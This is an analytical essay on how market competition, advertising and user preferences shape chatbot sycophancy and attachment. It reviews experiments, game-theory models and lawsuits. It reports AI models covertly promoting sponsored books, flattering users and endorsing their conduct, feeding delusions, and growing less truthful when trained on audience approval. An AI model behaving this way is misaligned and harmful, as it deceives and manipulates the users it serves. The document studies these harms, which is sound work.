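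Moving sponsored books from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share who picked a sponsored book more than doubled to 61.2%, compared with the roughly 20% expected from random choice. Openly warning people lowered the share to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was told to hide its purpose, fewer people picked a sponsored book, but still far more than with the search page, and hardly anyone could tell which books it was promoting.

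Customers might not notice or mind when a chatbot sells to them this way, and if they don't, competition won't stop companies from doing it. Participants could swap their chosen book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page.

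The ads in ChatGPT most resemble neutral placement, because they appear outside the answer and carry labels, so the experiment doesn't show that they manipulate anyone. It does suggest why a company might be tempted to let sponsors into its answers, since it could sell much more with little risk that users would notice. The stakes in the experiment were low, however, and people may resist more when choosing a mortgage or spending their own money. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, which included Anthropic's Claude and models from OpenAI and Google. All of them promoted books when told to, so restraint depends on the company that writes the instructions. Goutbeek found no major provider selling space inside answers as of April 2026, and wants the law to forbid it before companies come to rely on the income.

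### Decisions made under pressure

An incentive gives a company a reason to act, but it isn't evidence that the company acted on it. A few documented decisions are better evidence, though some of the most striking claims come from lawsuits.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Ms. A was using, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company brought the launch forward to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that some employees thought the tests were rushed. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for staff.

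Even if the allegation is true, it explains less about sycophancy than it seems to. The rushed tests in the Post's report concerned catastrophic dangers, and nearly a year later OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy in its release process. More weeks of testing would have helped only if someone had used them to look for sycophancy. The allegation would, however, show that a rival's timetable could override a safety plan, which matters for every kind of harm.

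The Raines also claim that OpenAI knew emotional attachment would bring it market dominance. Carlton (2025), in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, repeats this claim and attributes the chatbot's follow-up questions and professions of friendship to the same pursuit of engagement. Carlton served as a technical expert in the case, so hers is one side's account. But others can check her observation that ChatGPT would end a conversation when a user asked for copyrighted material but not when a user was in distress. That difference fits the market explanation, because copyright owners can sue for large sums. It also has a more innocent explanation, since a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognise than someone slowly losing hope.

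The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had warned OpenAI staff the month before of intense competitive pressure and told them that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a target by making its product more useful, and the report doesn't show that OpenAI met it by making ChatGPT more flattering. But it does show managers weighing a safer design against the number of people who would use it, as the market explanation predicts.

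Two companies publicly reversed changes that had upset their users, so the evidence for these cases doesn't depend on plaintiffs' claims. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold, and some grieved as if they had lost a friend. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In 2023, the companion app Replika had removed erotic role-play, and users described mourning a partner. The company soon restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

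Replika's decision to give way only to existing users, who already had an attachment to lose, fits the idea of attachment as a switching cost particularly well. If erotic role-play had been valuable mainly for attracting customers, the company would have wanted to offer it to new ones too. OpenAI's reversal, which followed protests from a small and very attached group, is harder to interpret because the cooler design survived. GPT-5 remained the standard model, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

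Giving way to such a group doesn't have to be cynical, either. Peoples told Harrison Dupré that a therapist's sudden death leaves perhaps 30 people without their therapist, whereas an overnight update to a chatbot could cause millions a similar loss. A company that cared only about its users' health might also have restored the old model for a while and withdrawn it more gradually. The reversals show that attached users can change what a company sells, but not why the company gave way.

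In 2023 a coalition of American states sued Meta over harm to young users. They allege that the company tested hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts, expected this to reduce painful comparisons with other people, and estimated that it would cost about 1% of advertising revenue. On Meta's 2024 revenue, that would be about $1.6 billion a year. Meta kept the counts visible unless users chose to hide them. It disputes the states' case, and said in 2021 that some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying. If the states are right about the estimate, even a modest loss of revenue could deter a company from making a change it expected to help users. No comparable estimate has come to light of the revenue a company would lose by making a chatbot less warm or flattering.

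### Reasons to build it differently

The comparison with social media fails because the costs differ. Showing someone another Instagram post costs Meta almost nothing, but a chatbot company pays for computing power every time it generates a reply. Goutbeek concedes that the ideal subscriber gets "maximum value from minimal use". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it more than expected.

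Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. A subscriber who sends 10 messages a day costs the company $3 a month, leaving it $17, while one who sends 100 a day costs $30, a loss of $10. With advertising, more use can raise profit instead, but only if the ads earn more than a cent per reply. OpenAI lets people on the free plan refuse ads in return for fewer daily messages, which suggests that it sees ads as payment for use that would otherwise lose money.

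A company that earns its money from subscriptions has good reason to avoid very long conversations, because each reply costs money to compute, but it has no such reason to avoid attachment. A subscriber who is fond of a chatbot is more likely to renew, and the most profitable subscriber would be one who is too attached to cancel but rarely uses it. A company whose investors are funding growth may also accept losses on its heaviest users to gain a larger audience. The cost of computing is therefore evidence against one part of the market explanation, that companies want people to talk for as long as possible, but not against the rest.

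Business customers, by contrast, have reason to pay for accuracy, because a law firm or a software company loses money when a chatbot agrees with an employee's mistake. Chatbot makers often build their business and consumer products on the same models, so a correction made for one group can reach the other. But they can also tune the products separately, and businesses don't always get the more careful one. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the programming interface that businesses use than in the ordinary chat window.

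Companies in the same market have also made different choices about advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promised in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads because it should act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, revealed that Google was preparing ads for its Gemini chatbot based on people's conversations, though no launch date exists yet. The evidence is a job advertisement for an engineering director. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, adds that Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work.

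These differences show that the market doesn't force every company into the same business model, but the companies also face different pressures. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would with its hundreds of millions of free users. A promise that costs a company little today is also a poor guide to what the company will do when keeping it costs more. Goutbeek points out that OpenAI has since abandoned its non-profit structure to attract investment and that Anthropic has dropped an earlier safety pledge.

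Timing is a more serious problem for the argument about advertising. ChatGPT carried no ads when Ms. A fell ill, or when OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update. Claude had no ads either, yet one version missed a simulated user's psychosis and the next caught it. Advertising wasn't necessary for the bad designs, and a company could fix one without changing how it earned money. By Goutbeek's own account of how platforms decline, ChatGPT in 2025 should still have been in the early stage, when investors' money pays for a product that serves its users well.

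The account could still hold if flattery was part of what attracted people at that stage. A company trying to win users would then have had a reason to supply it long before it had any advertisers. Competition for users would be the main pressure, and advertising could later reinforce it. The market explanation would then depend on whether people really prefer chatbots that flatter them, which Goutbeek mostly assumes.

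Researchers could now test how advertising affects a chatbot by comparing ChatGPT's plans. OpenAI builds all of them, but the free and Go plans carry ads and Plus does not. Researchers could send identical conversations to each plan every few months, making sure that the same model was answering. If the versions with ads became warmer, more flattering or more inclined to prolong a conversation while Plus stayed the same, advertising would be the most likely cause. If all the plans changed together, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the way OpenAI trains its models or its competition with Google for users.

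## Does competition make chatbots safer or more harmful?

Economists usually expect competition to protect customers, because a firm that treats them badly loses them to a rival. The market explanation of chatbot harm implies that competition instead pushes firms towards harmful designs that none would choose alone. Either can happen, depending mainly on whether users notice the harm and whether the extra time they spend on a harmful chatbot would otherwise have gone to other chatbots or to the rest of their lives.

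### A game with two firms

An invented example shows how competition can make chatbots more harmful. Two firms, A and B, sell similar chatbots, and each chooses between a cautious design and one that maximises users' attachment. The table gives their yearly profits, with firm A's first.

| | B is cautious | B maximises attachment |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A maximises attachment** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

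If B is cautious, A earns 10 by being cautious too and 13 by maximising attachment. If B maximises attachment, A earns 4 by staying cautious and 7 by copying B. The harmful design therefore earns A 3 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 if both had stayed cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a collective action problem.

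Suppose a company with the harmful design may have to pay for the injuries it causes. The expected penalty is the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a one-in-ten chance of paying 40 counts as 4. With that penalty, the harmful design earns 9 against a cautious rival and 3 against a harmful one. The cautious design still earns 10 and 4, so it is now more profitable in both cases. Any expected penalty above 3 makes caution more profitable, because 3 is what a firm gains from the harmful design. Both firms then choose the cautious design, earn 10 each and never pay the penalty. An expected penalty of 2 would lower their profits to 5 each, and both would keep the harmful design.

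If the penalty of 4 applies only to A, A becomes cautious, but B faces no penalty and keeps maximising attachment. A's profit falls from 7 to 4, while B's rises from 7 to 13. If users divide between the firms in proportion to profits, about three-quarters of them now use B's harmful chatbot. Everyone used a harmful chatbot before the penalty, so this is an improvement, but only about half as large as an equal split of users would have given.

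Users can impose a penalty themselves by leaving. Suppose one firm is cautious and the other harmful, and some of the harmed users notice the harm and switch, moving 4 of profit to the cautious firm. The cautious firm now earns 8 and the harmful one 9. If both firms are harmful, users have no safer firm to switch to, and each firm still earns 7. A firm therefore earns more by being cautious whatever its rival does. It earns 10 rather than 9 if the rival is cautious, and 8 rather than 7 if the rival is harmful. In this version, competition makes chatbots safer without any court stepping in.

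The threshold is again 3, so the outcome depends on how many harmed users notice and leave. If those users are together worth 10 to the company and 25% of them notice and leave, the company loses 2.5 and keeps the harmful design. If 40% do, it loses 4 and changes the design. Attachment weakens this discipline, because some people who notice the harm will stay anyway.

Companies also compete year after year, which gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose each stays cautious for as long as the other does. A firm that abandons caution gains 3 this year, then loses 3 in every later year as both settle at 7 instead of 10. If it values profit next year at more than half as much as the same profit this year, it does better to stay cautious. But each firm would need to see when the other changed its design, and companies train their models in private. A new competitor with no users to lose could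 also choose not to be cautious.

### What a monopolist would do

A single company that owned both chatbots would earn 20 from two cautious designs, 17 from one of each and 14 from two harmful ones. It would make both cautious, because in this game the harmful design gains only by taking users from the other chatbot. But if the harmful design increased total use by taking time from people's sleep, work or friends, a monopolist would want that extra use too.

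Ichihashi and Kim (2022) worked out when competition helps and when it hurts in *Addictive Platforms*. In their model, free platforms earn money from the time people spend on them, and each platform's owner decides how addictive to make it. Making a platform more addictive makes it less worth joining, but makes each extra minute there worth more to users who have joined. Users see how addictive each platform is, decide which ones to join, and then divide their time among them.

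In one version of the model, a user splits two hours a day between two platforms, and what she gets from each depends on her time there minus its addictiveness, both measured in minutes. If neither is addictive, she spends an hour on each. If one platform raises its addictiveness to 30 minutes, she spends 75 minutes there and 45 on the other. If the second does the same, she goes back to an hour on each, so neither platform has gained anything, but she now gets only as much from each hour as she used to get from half an hour.

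A monopolist that already had her full two hours would have no reason to do this. The result reverses if she has plenty of time to spare, because addictiveness then increases the total time she spends. A monopolist will make its platform as addictive as it can without putting her off joining. Competition then helps her, because she can refuse a bad platform and use another.

Most chatbot users are probably in the second situation. If an average ChatGPT session lasts about 12 minutes, as the comparison with Character.AI implies, most people could easily spend longer. Someone who already spends every free evening with a companion chatbot is closer to the first, because a rival can gain that person's time mainly by taking it from the current companion. If the model applies to chatbots at all, competition is probably most dangerous for the heaviest users.

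The model also relies on users' foresight. Ichihashi and Kim write that it suits people who know they are susceptible and may stay away for that reason. Their caution restrains the platforms. Few chatbot users expect to become attached, so competition restrains chatbot makers less.

In the model, platforms that charge a fixed price regardless of use choose not to be addictive, because extra time earns them nothing. This is the pattern the payment test would check for. Even so, users can sometimes be better off with free, addictive platforms. Someone who can fall back on several engaging services loses little by refusing another, so each has to offer her a better deal. However, the model has no renewals, so it leaves out subscribers who keep paying because they can't bear to cancel.

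### Harms that customers overlook

A safer company may not profit from trying to win customers by telling them about a harm they overlook. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Guests don't think about these extras when they book, so competition leads the hotel to advertise the room at $80.

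Suppose an honest rival charges $100, includes the extras and runs advertisements exposing the trick. Guests who understand the advertisements can still stay at the first hotel and avoid its extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If the inconvenience bothers them as much as paying $10, the $80 room costs them the equivalent of $90, still less than $100. The honest hotel therefore teaches its rival's guests to avoid the extras but attracts none of them, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

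The trick works only if enough people fall for it, because their spending pays for the cheap room. If a share *s* of guests overlook the extras, competition brings the price of the room to 100 − 20*s* dollars. An informed guest pays that plus $10 of inconvenience, which comes to less than $100 only when *s* is more than half. In general, hiding a charge pays when

share of customers who overlook it > cost of avoiding it ÷ the charge

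This condition doesn't depend on the number of competitors. With fewer hotels, rooms would cost more, but the extras would be just as expensive and well hidden. A monopolist would exploit the same guests but keep the proceeds, whereas competing hotels return them to customers through cheaper rooms. In *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Sarver (2024) likewise concludes that competition may reduce firms' profits to zero while the inefficient prices and poor information persist. Competition does help a little if educating the public has a fixed cost, because firms then hide extras more often when they have fewer competitors.

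George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made a broader argument in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. They compare chances for profit to short supermarket queues, which soon disappear as shoppers join them. Likewise, if sellers could profit from a human weakness, one eventually will, and more scrupulous firms may have to follow or lose business. This explains why free markets produce deceptive products, but not how many customers those products win or how quickly people learn to avoid them.

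People rarely consider dependence when they choose a chatbot, just as they rarely consider telephone charges when they choose a hotel. A company that advertised its chatbot as less likely to encourage delusions might only teach people to be more careful with the one they already use.

But a lonely person can't decide to be unmoved by a chatbot's affection as easily as a hotel guest can bring a phone. Suppose the harm costs a user $20 and avoiding it costs $18. By the same condition, hiding the harm would be profitable only if more than nine in ten users overlooked it, so an honest company would have a better chance of attracting users by explaining the danger, though they would still have to believe it applied to them. The comparison is also imperfect because the hotel receives the telephone charge, whereas a chatbot company doesn't receive what a user loses by falling ill.

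Gabaix and Laibson expect customers to do some learning, and cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer hidden fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, and firms invent new fees. Bank customers also learn from charges on their statements, while chatbot users get no statement showing that they have stopped seeing friends.

### When companies' biases cancel out

Competition can also protect users when every company wants to steer them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a user, Alice, who must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. Several AI companies know more than she does, and each has its own preferences about what she should do. Each company commits to a plan for how its chatbot will reply at every point in a conversation, much as a real company fixes a model's behavior when releasing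 it. Alice knows the plans, talks to the chatbots, updates her beliefs and takes the action that looks best to her.

The theorems don't require any company to share Alice's interests. They require what Collina and colleagues call market alignment, which means that some weighted average of the companies' preferences comes close to hers:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the value of an outcome to Alice, and U₁ and U₂ are its values to the companies. The weights w cannot be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. The condition must hold for every action and every state of the world.

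Their example is a doctor who consults chatbots made by drug companies. Suppose two companies each value the patient's recovery, but each adds 2 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug. If the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, the average of the companies' preferences is the patient's benefit plus 1, whichever drug it is. The biases cancel, so the average ranks the two drugs exactly as the doctor would.

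This is enough to make deception unstable. If the chatbots led the doctor to the wrong drug, a better choice would raise her score and therefore the average of the companies' scores, so at least one company would gain by giving her better information. The companies stop changing their plans only when none can gain by changing its plan alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees under this condition. First, if a perfectly aligned chatbot could teach Alice her best action, she learns it in every equilibrium. Second, if an aligned chatbot could teach her roughly what each action is worth, she does nearly as well when she reports her beliefs truthfully and picks the better action usually but not always. Third, if she tests all the chatbots beforehand and then uses only the best one, she does about as well as with an aligned chatbot.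 This last guarantee needs no further assumption about who knows what.

They also tested how easily the condition can hold. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, as did 100 versions of it with reworded instructions. A weighted mix of the versions matched the original model's judgments substantially better than the best single version did. Film ratings and answers to opinion polls gave similar results. But the errors cancel because rewording scatters them in different directions.

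Commercial motives may not be scattered in this way. Suppose every company values the user's welfare but adds 2 points when she becomes attached. Any average of their preferences then includes those 2 points, and adding more such companies won't remove them. A company that loses money on long conversations would help. If it subtracts 2 points for her attachment, the average of its preferences and those of one other company matches her welfare again. By this reasoning, adding one company with a different source of income could protect users better than adding a dozen that depend on advertising.

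The theorems also assume that Alice is a much better judge than most people. She knows how each chatbot will behave, draws the right conclusions from its answers and values outcomes by what is good for her. Even in the version with a trial period, she has to measure how well each chatbot serves her, which may differ from how much she enjoys it. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost much of their early appeal within a month, so someone who judged by the first session might choose the wrong one.

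Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the argument to many users who want different things. They use a weaker condition, in which each company's preferences are a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and a weighted mix of the companies' parts for a given user comes close to what that user wants. Under this condition, if companies can personalise their chatbots, every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned chatbot that had only the information all the companies share.

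The guarantee can fail if a company has to offer everyone the same chatbot, as it does when it publishes a model for anyone to download. The company may then withhold information that would help most people because it dislikes what a few would do with it. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the chatbots reveal almost nothing useful. They restore the guarantee by making some further assumptions and requiring a stronger condition, that companies' own preferences are positive mixes of what users want. They tested both the original and the stronger condition on survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition.

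This defence of personalisation is surprising, since a chatbot's memory can feed a delusion and make the chatbot harder to leave. The theorem assumes that users try out the chatbots and pick the best one for them, with no shared history to lose. If personalisation makes people less willing to switch, their choice puts less pressure on companies to be honest.

Adding a new model to a market can leave users slightly worse off, even when they choose what suits them best. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) describe platforms that select models from a common stock and compete for users. In one example, two platforms offer different models, each better for half of the users, and average satisfaction is 0.85. When a new model that suits everyone fairly well becomes available, both platforms adopt it. Some users lose the model that suited them better, and average satisfaction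 falls to 0.84. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) also finds that competition has an ambiguous effect on users when a platform's quality depends on data from its other users. These losses come from the way products spread through a market and can occur without deception.

### Training models to win an audience

The theorems assume that companies plan perfectly. In practice, they often train a model on whatever people prefer and find out later what it has learned. El and Zou imitated this process in *Moloch's Bargain*, released in October 2025. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.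 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who read two messages at a time, explained what they thought of each and picked one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before each one, and discarded the rest. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why a message had worked. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

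| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

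False claims increased in five of the six rows, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Some of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention the material, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

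The changes look larger as percentages because the starting numbers are small. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches means that about 27 out of 1,024 were misleading, up from 23. The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists Llama's gain in votes alongside rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, but those two figures are for Qwen. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers, so training on approval can have side effects that don't help a company win.

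El and Zou checked one result with people, who compared pairs of pitches and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. This confirms that the trained model's pitches were more persuasive, but not that people would still have preferred them after the product arrived.

Some of the harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with demographic details such as age and income, the models still won more contests. Misleading pitches rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't rise on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The evidence is therefore strongest for misleading pitches and populism.

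The simulated audience could not look anything up, return a faulty product or remember who had lied to it. El and Zou accept that real people can check claims and punish fabrication, which might make the models more honest. The experiment therefore shows what models can learn when only first impressions count, as in the first form of the two-firm game, before users notice the harm and leave.

When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service, the service rejected the election task. They found no similar safeguard against training models to sell products or attract engagement.

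### Sellers competing for an AI shopper

When people ask a chatbot to shop for them, sellers start competing to persuade it. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market with six sellers, one shopping platform and an AI agent that chose what to buy. The agent weighed quality and price but, like real models, favoured products near the top of a list. In a test that Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half of the list 77% of the time. The platform chose how much its ranking depended on sellers' bids rather than quality. Sellers chose how much to bid and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to sway the agent. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating.

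Shoppers ended up with 37.1% less value, measured as quality minus price, than in a market with honest descriptions and a ranking based on quality. When only the platform learned, they lost 27.0%. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, shoppers gained 9.6%, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could invest more in their descriptions.

Competition among sellers therefore helped or hurt depending on the platform's rules. In a further test with fixed rules, competition helped shoppers as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking. When bids alone decided the order, it left them 69.2% worse off. Adding sellers did not reliably protect shoppers, who lost 17.3% with four sellers, 37.1% with six and 20.4% with 36. Sellers' profits also fell by 21.5% as they spent more on bids.

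Affonso concludes that better alignment, meaning that the agent gives more weight to quality, offers shoppers only limited protection, but the detailed results are more encouraging. Quadrupling that weight relative to the agent's biases cut shoppers' loss from 37.1% to 10.6%, and removing the biases eliminated it. Having shoppers overrule half of the agent's choices and pick the best product themselves still left a loss of 15.1%. In this simulation, correcting the product would have solved the problem even though the platform and sellers kept all their reasons to exploit it. However, the simulated sellers had only a fixed set of tricks, and real sellers might look for new weaknesses once the old ones were gone.

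More platforms would give an agent more products to choose from, but also more claims that might be false. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) separates the two effects. If the best product already available is worth 0.8 to the user, a new platform whose best is worth 0.9 can add 0.1, while one whose best is worth 0.7 adds nothing. Platforms can also misreport how good their products are, and the losses from the resulting bad choices may outweigh the gain from a wider range.

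Affonso's simulation leaves out competition between agents. It had only one platform and one agent, so no company could profit by selling shoppers an agent that was harder to fool. In a real market a company might, if shoppers could tell which agents were harder to fool. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that many could not, since few people in it could tell what a chatbot was promoting.

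## Do users reward the designs that harm them?

The market explanation depends on users favouring designs that harm them. This assumption is built into the two-firm game, where the harmful design earns higher profits. If people disliked flattery or soon tired of it, a company would lose money by supplying it, and competition would make chatbots less flattering. Experiments with thousands of people have had conflicting results, partly because researchers offered participants different choices.

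### Advice on small decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 American adults the kinds of decisions that economists study, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how much tedious work to take on for pay. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30. For each decision, participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then chose without help for about a third of the decisions, and talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing for the rest. One version of the chatbot imitated products like ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random.

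Even the baseline version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their baseline chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. If flattery distorts decisions, a flattering chatbot should push such people further apart. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). The baseline chatbot reduced this gap, which Conlon and Schwardmann call polarisation, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

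This is probably because the chatbot both flattered and informed people. It told one participant who was inclined to take on more counting jobs that this could raise their earnings, but also that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to it made smaller errors, but with the more sycophantic version, errors were about as large as with no chatbot. That version also made people more certain of their choices than the baseline version did, although it seems to have improved their accuracy less.

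The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who had already chosen one could move only towards the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' stated certainty, the reduction was about 0.13.

Participants' preferences after the conversations matter more for the market explanation. They rated each conversation, then chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one in a later task, knowing that the choice might take effect. About 65% wanted the same one. The more sycophantic version lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points. Participants also rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, and the difference in demand is only weakly significant, but they count against the idea that a company can attract users by adding flattery.

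The underlying model mattered more. Participants were over 5 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o. People who didn't know which model they were talking to tended to prefer the newer one, although some ChatGPT users had mourned GPT-4o.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies were supplying more flattery. They sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Every model favoured the user's side, but 35 were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all 54 were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Even if the rise was real, at that rate models would need about ten years to reach the level of the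 more sycophantic version.

If competition were driving companies to flatter users more each year, we would expect a clearer trend. But *DelusionEval* found more delusional replies after hundreds of messages, and a model's first reply to a question about savings is weak evidence of how it behaves that late in a conversation.

The experiment also did not include a chatbot less flattering than those already on sale. The results suggest that a company gains nothing by adding flattery, but they do not show what it would lose by removing some, which is the choice a company faces when it considers a safer design.

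### Being told you are right

Flattery may be more welcome when a person's own conduct is in question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

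Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

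People who talked to the approving version judged themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably not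 protect them from its flattery.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann find little evidence that market forces are making its effects worse. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and most of us would rather hear that we behaved well. They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already tended to agree with one that agreed even more, and people who dislike condemnation may not want the extra agreement.

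Cheng and colleagues also claim more than they measured when they write that sycophancy drives engagement. They asked people whether they would return, but didn't observe whether anyone did.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A person deciding how to invest wants to make money, and flattery doesn't help with that. A person who has quarrelled with a friend may want to feel justified, and an approving chatbot satisfies that wish immediately. Part of the harm then falls on the friend who never gets an apology. This externality gives the user little reason to switch to a more honest chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a chatbot's help more often when a task had a correct answer and less often when it raised a moral question, but none of the tasks concerned a participant's own past behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm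 where people's identity or pride is at stake.

Research on warm chatbots suggests how both results could be true. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found moderately warm versions more engaging than either cold or very warm ones. If demand for flattery also peaks in the middle, people would prefer a fairly agreeable chatbot to either a disapproving or a very agreeable one. Competition would then push companies towards the peak but not beyond it. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that existing models are already close to it. Companies may not find the peak reliably, though, since users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic update that the company withdrew days after its release.

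A peak in popularity would limit how far competition could push a design, but the most popular level might still be unsafe. Attachment also peaked at moderate warmth, so a company that gave users the warmth they liked best would also make them most attached.

These averages may also hide the users who matter most. All three research teams recruited from the general public, so few participants would have been at risk of psychosis. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly were moved away from their initial leanings more than other participants, which suggests that regular users aren't especially easy to mislead. But a weekly user is very different from someone who spends whole nights talking to a chatbot, as Ms. A did. If only 1% of users strongly preferred a chatbot that endorsed their delusions, their preference would barely change the averages in any of these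 experiments.

### Liking less and wanting more

A rating given after one conversation can't show whether a habit is forming. Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people with an addiction may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues designed their research to detect when liking and wanting diverge in this way.

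Alongside their trial of 2,028 daily users, Kirk and colleagues ran a second in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The two trials total 3,534 people, although they gave the number as 3,532 in the first version of their paper.

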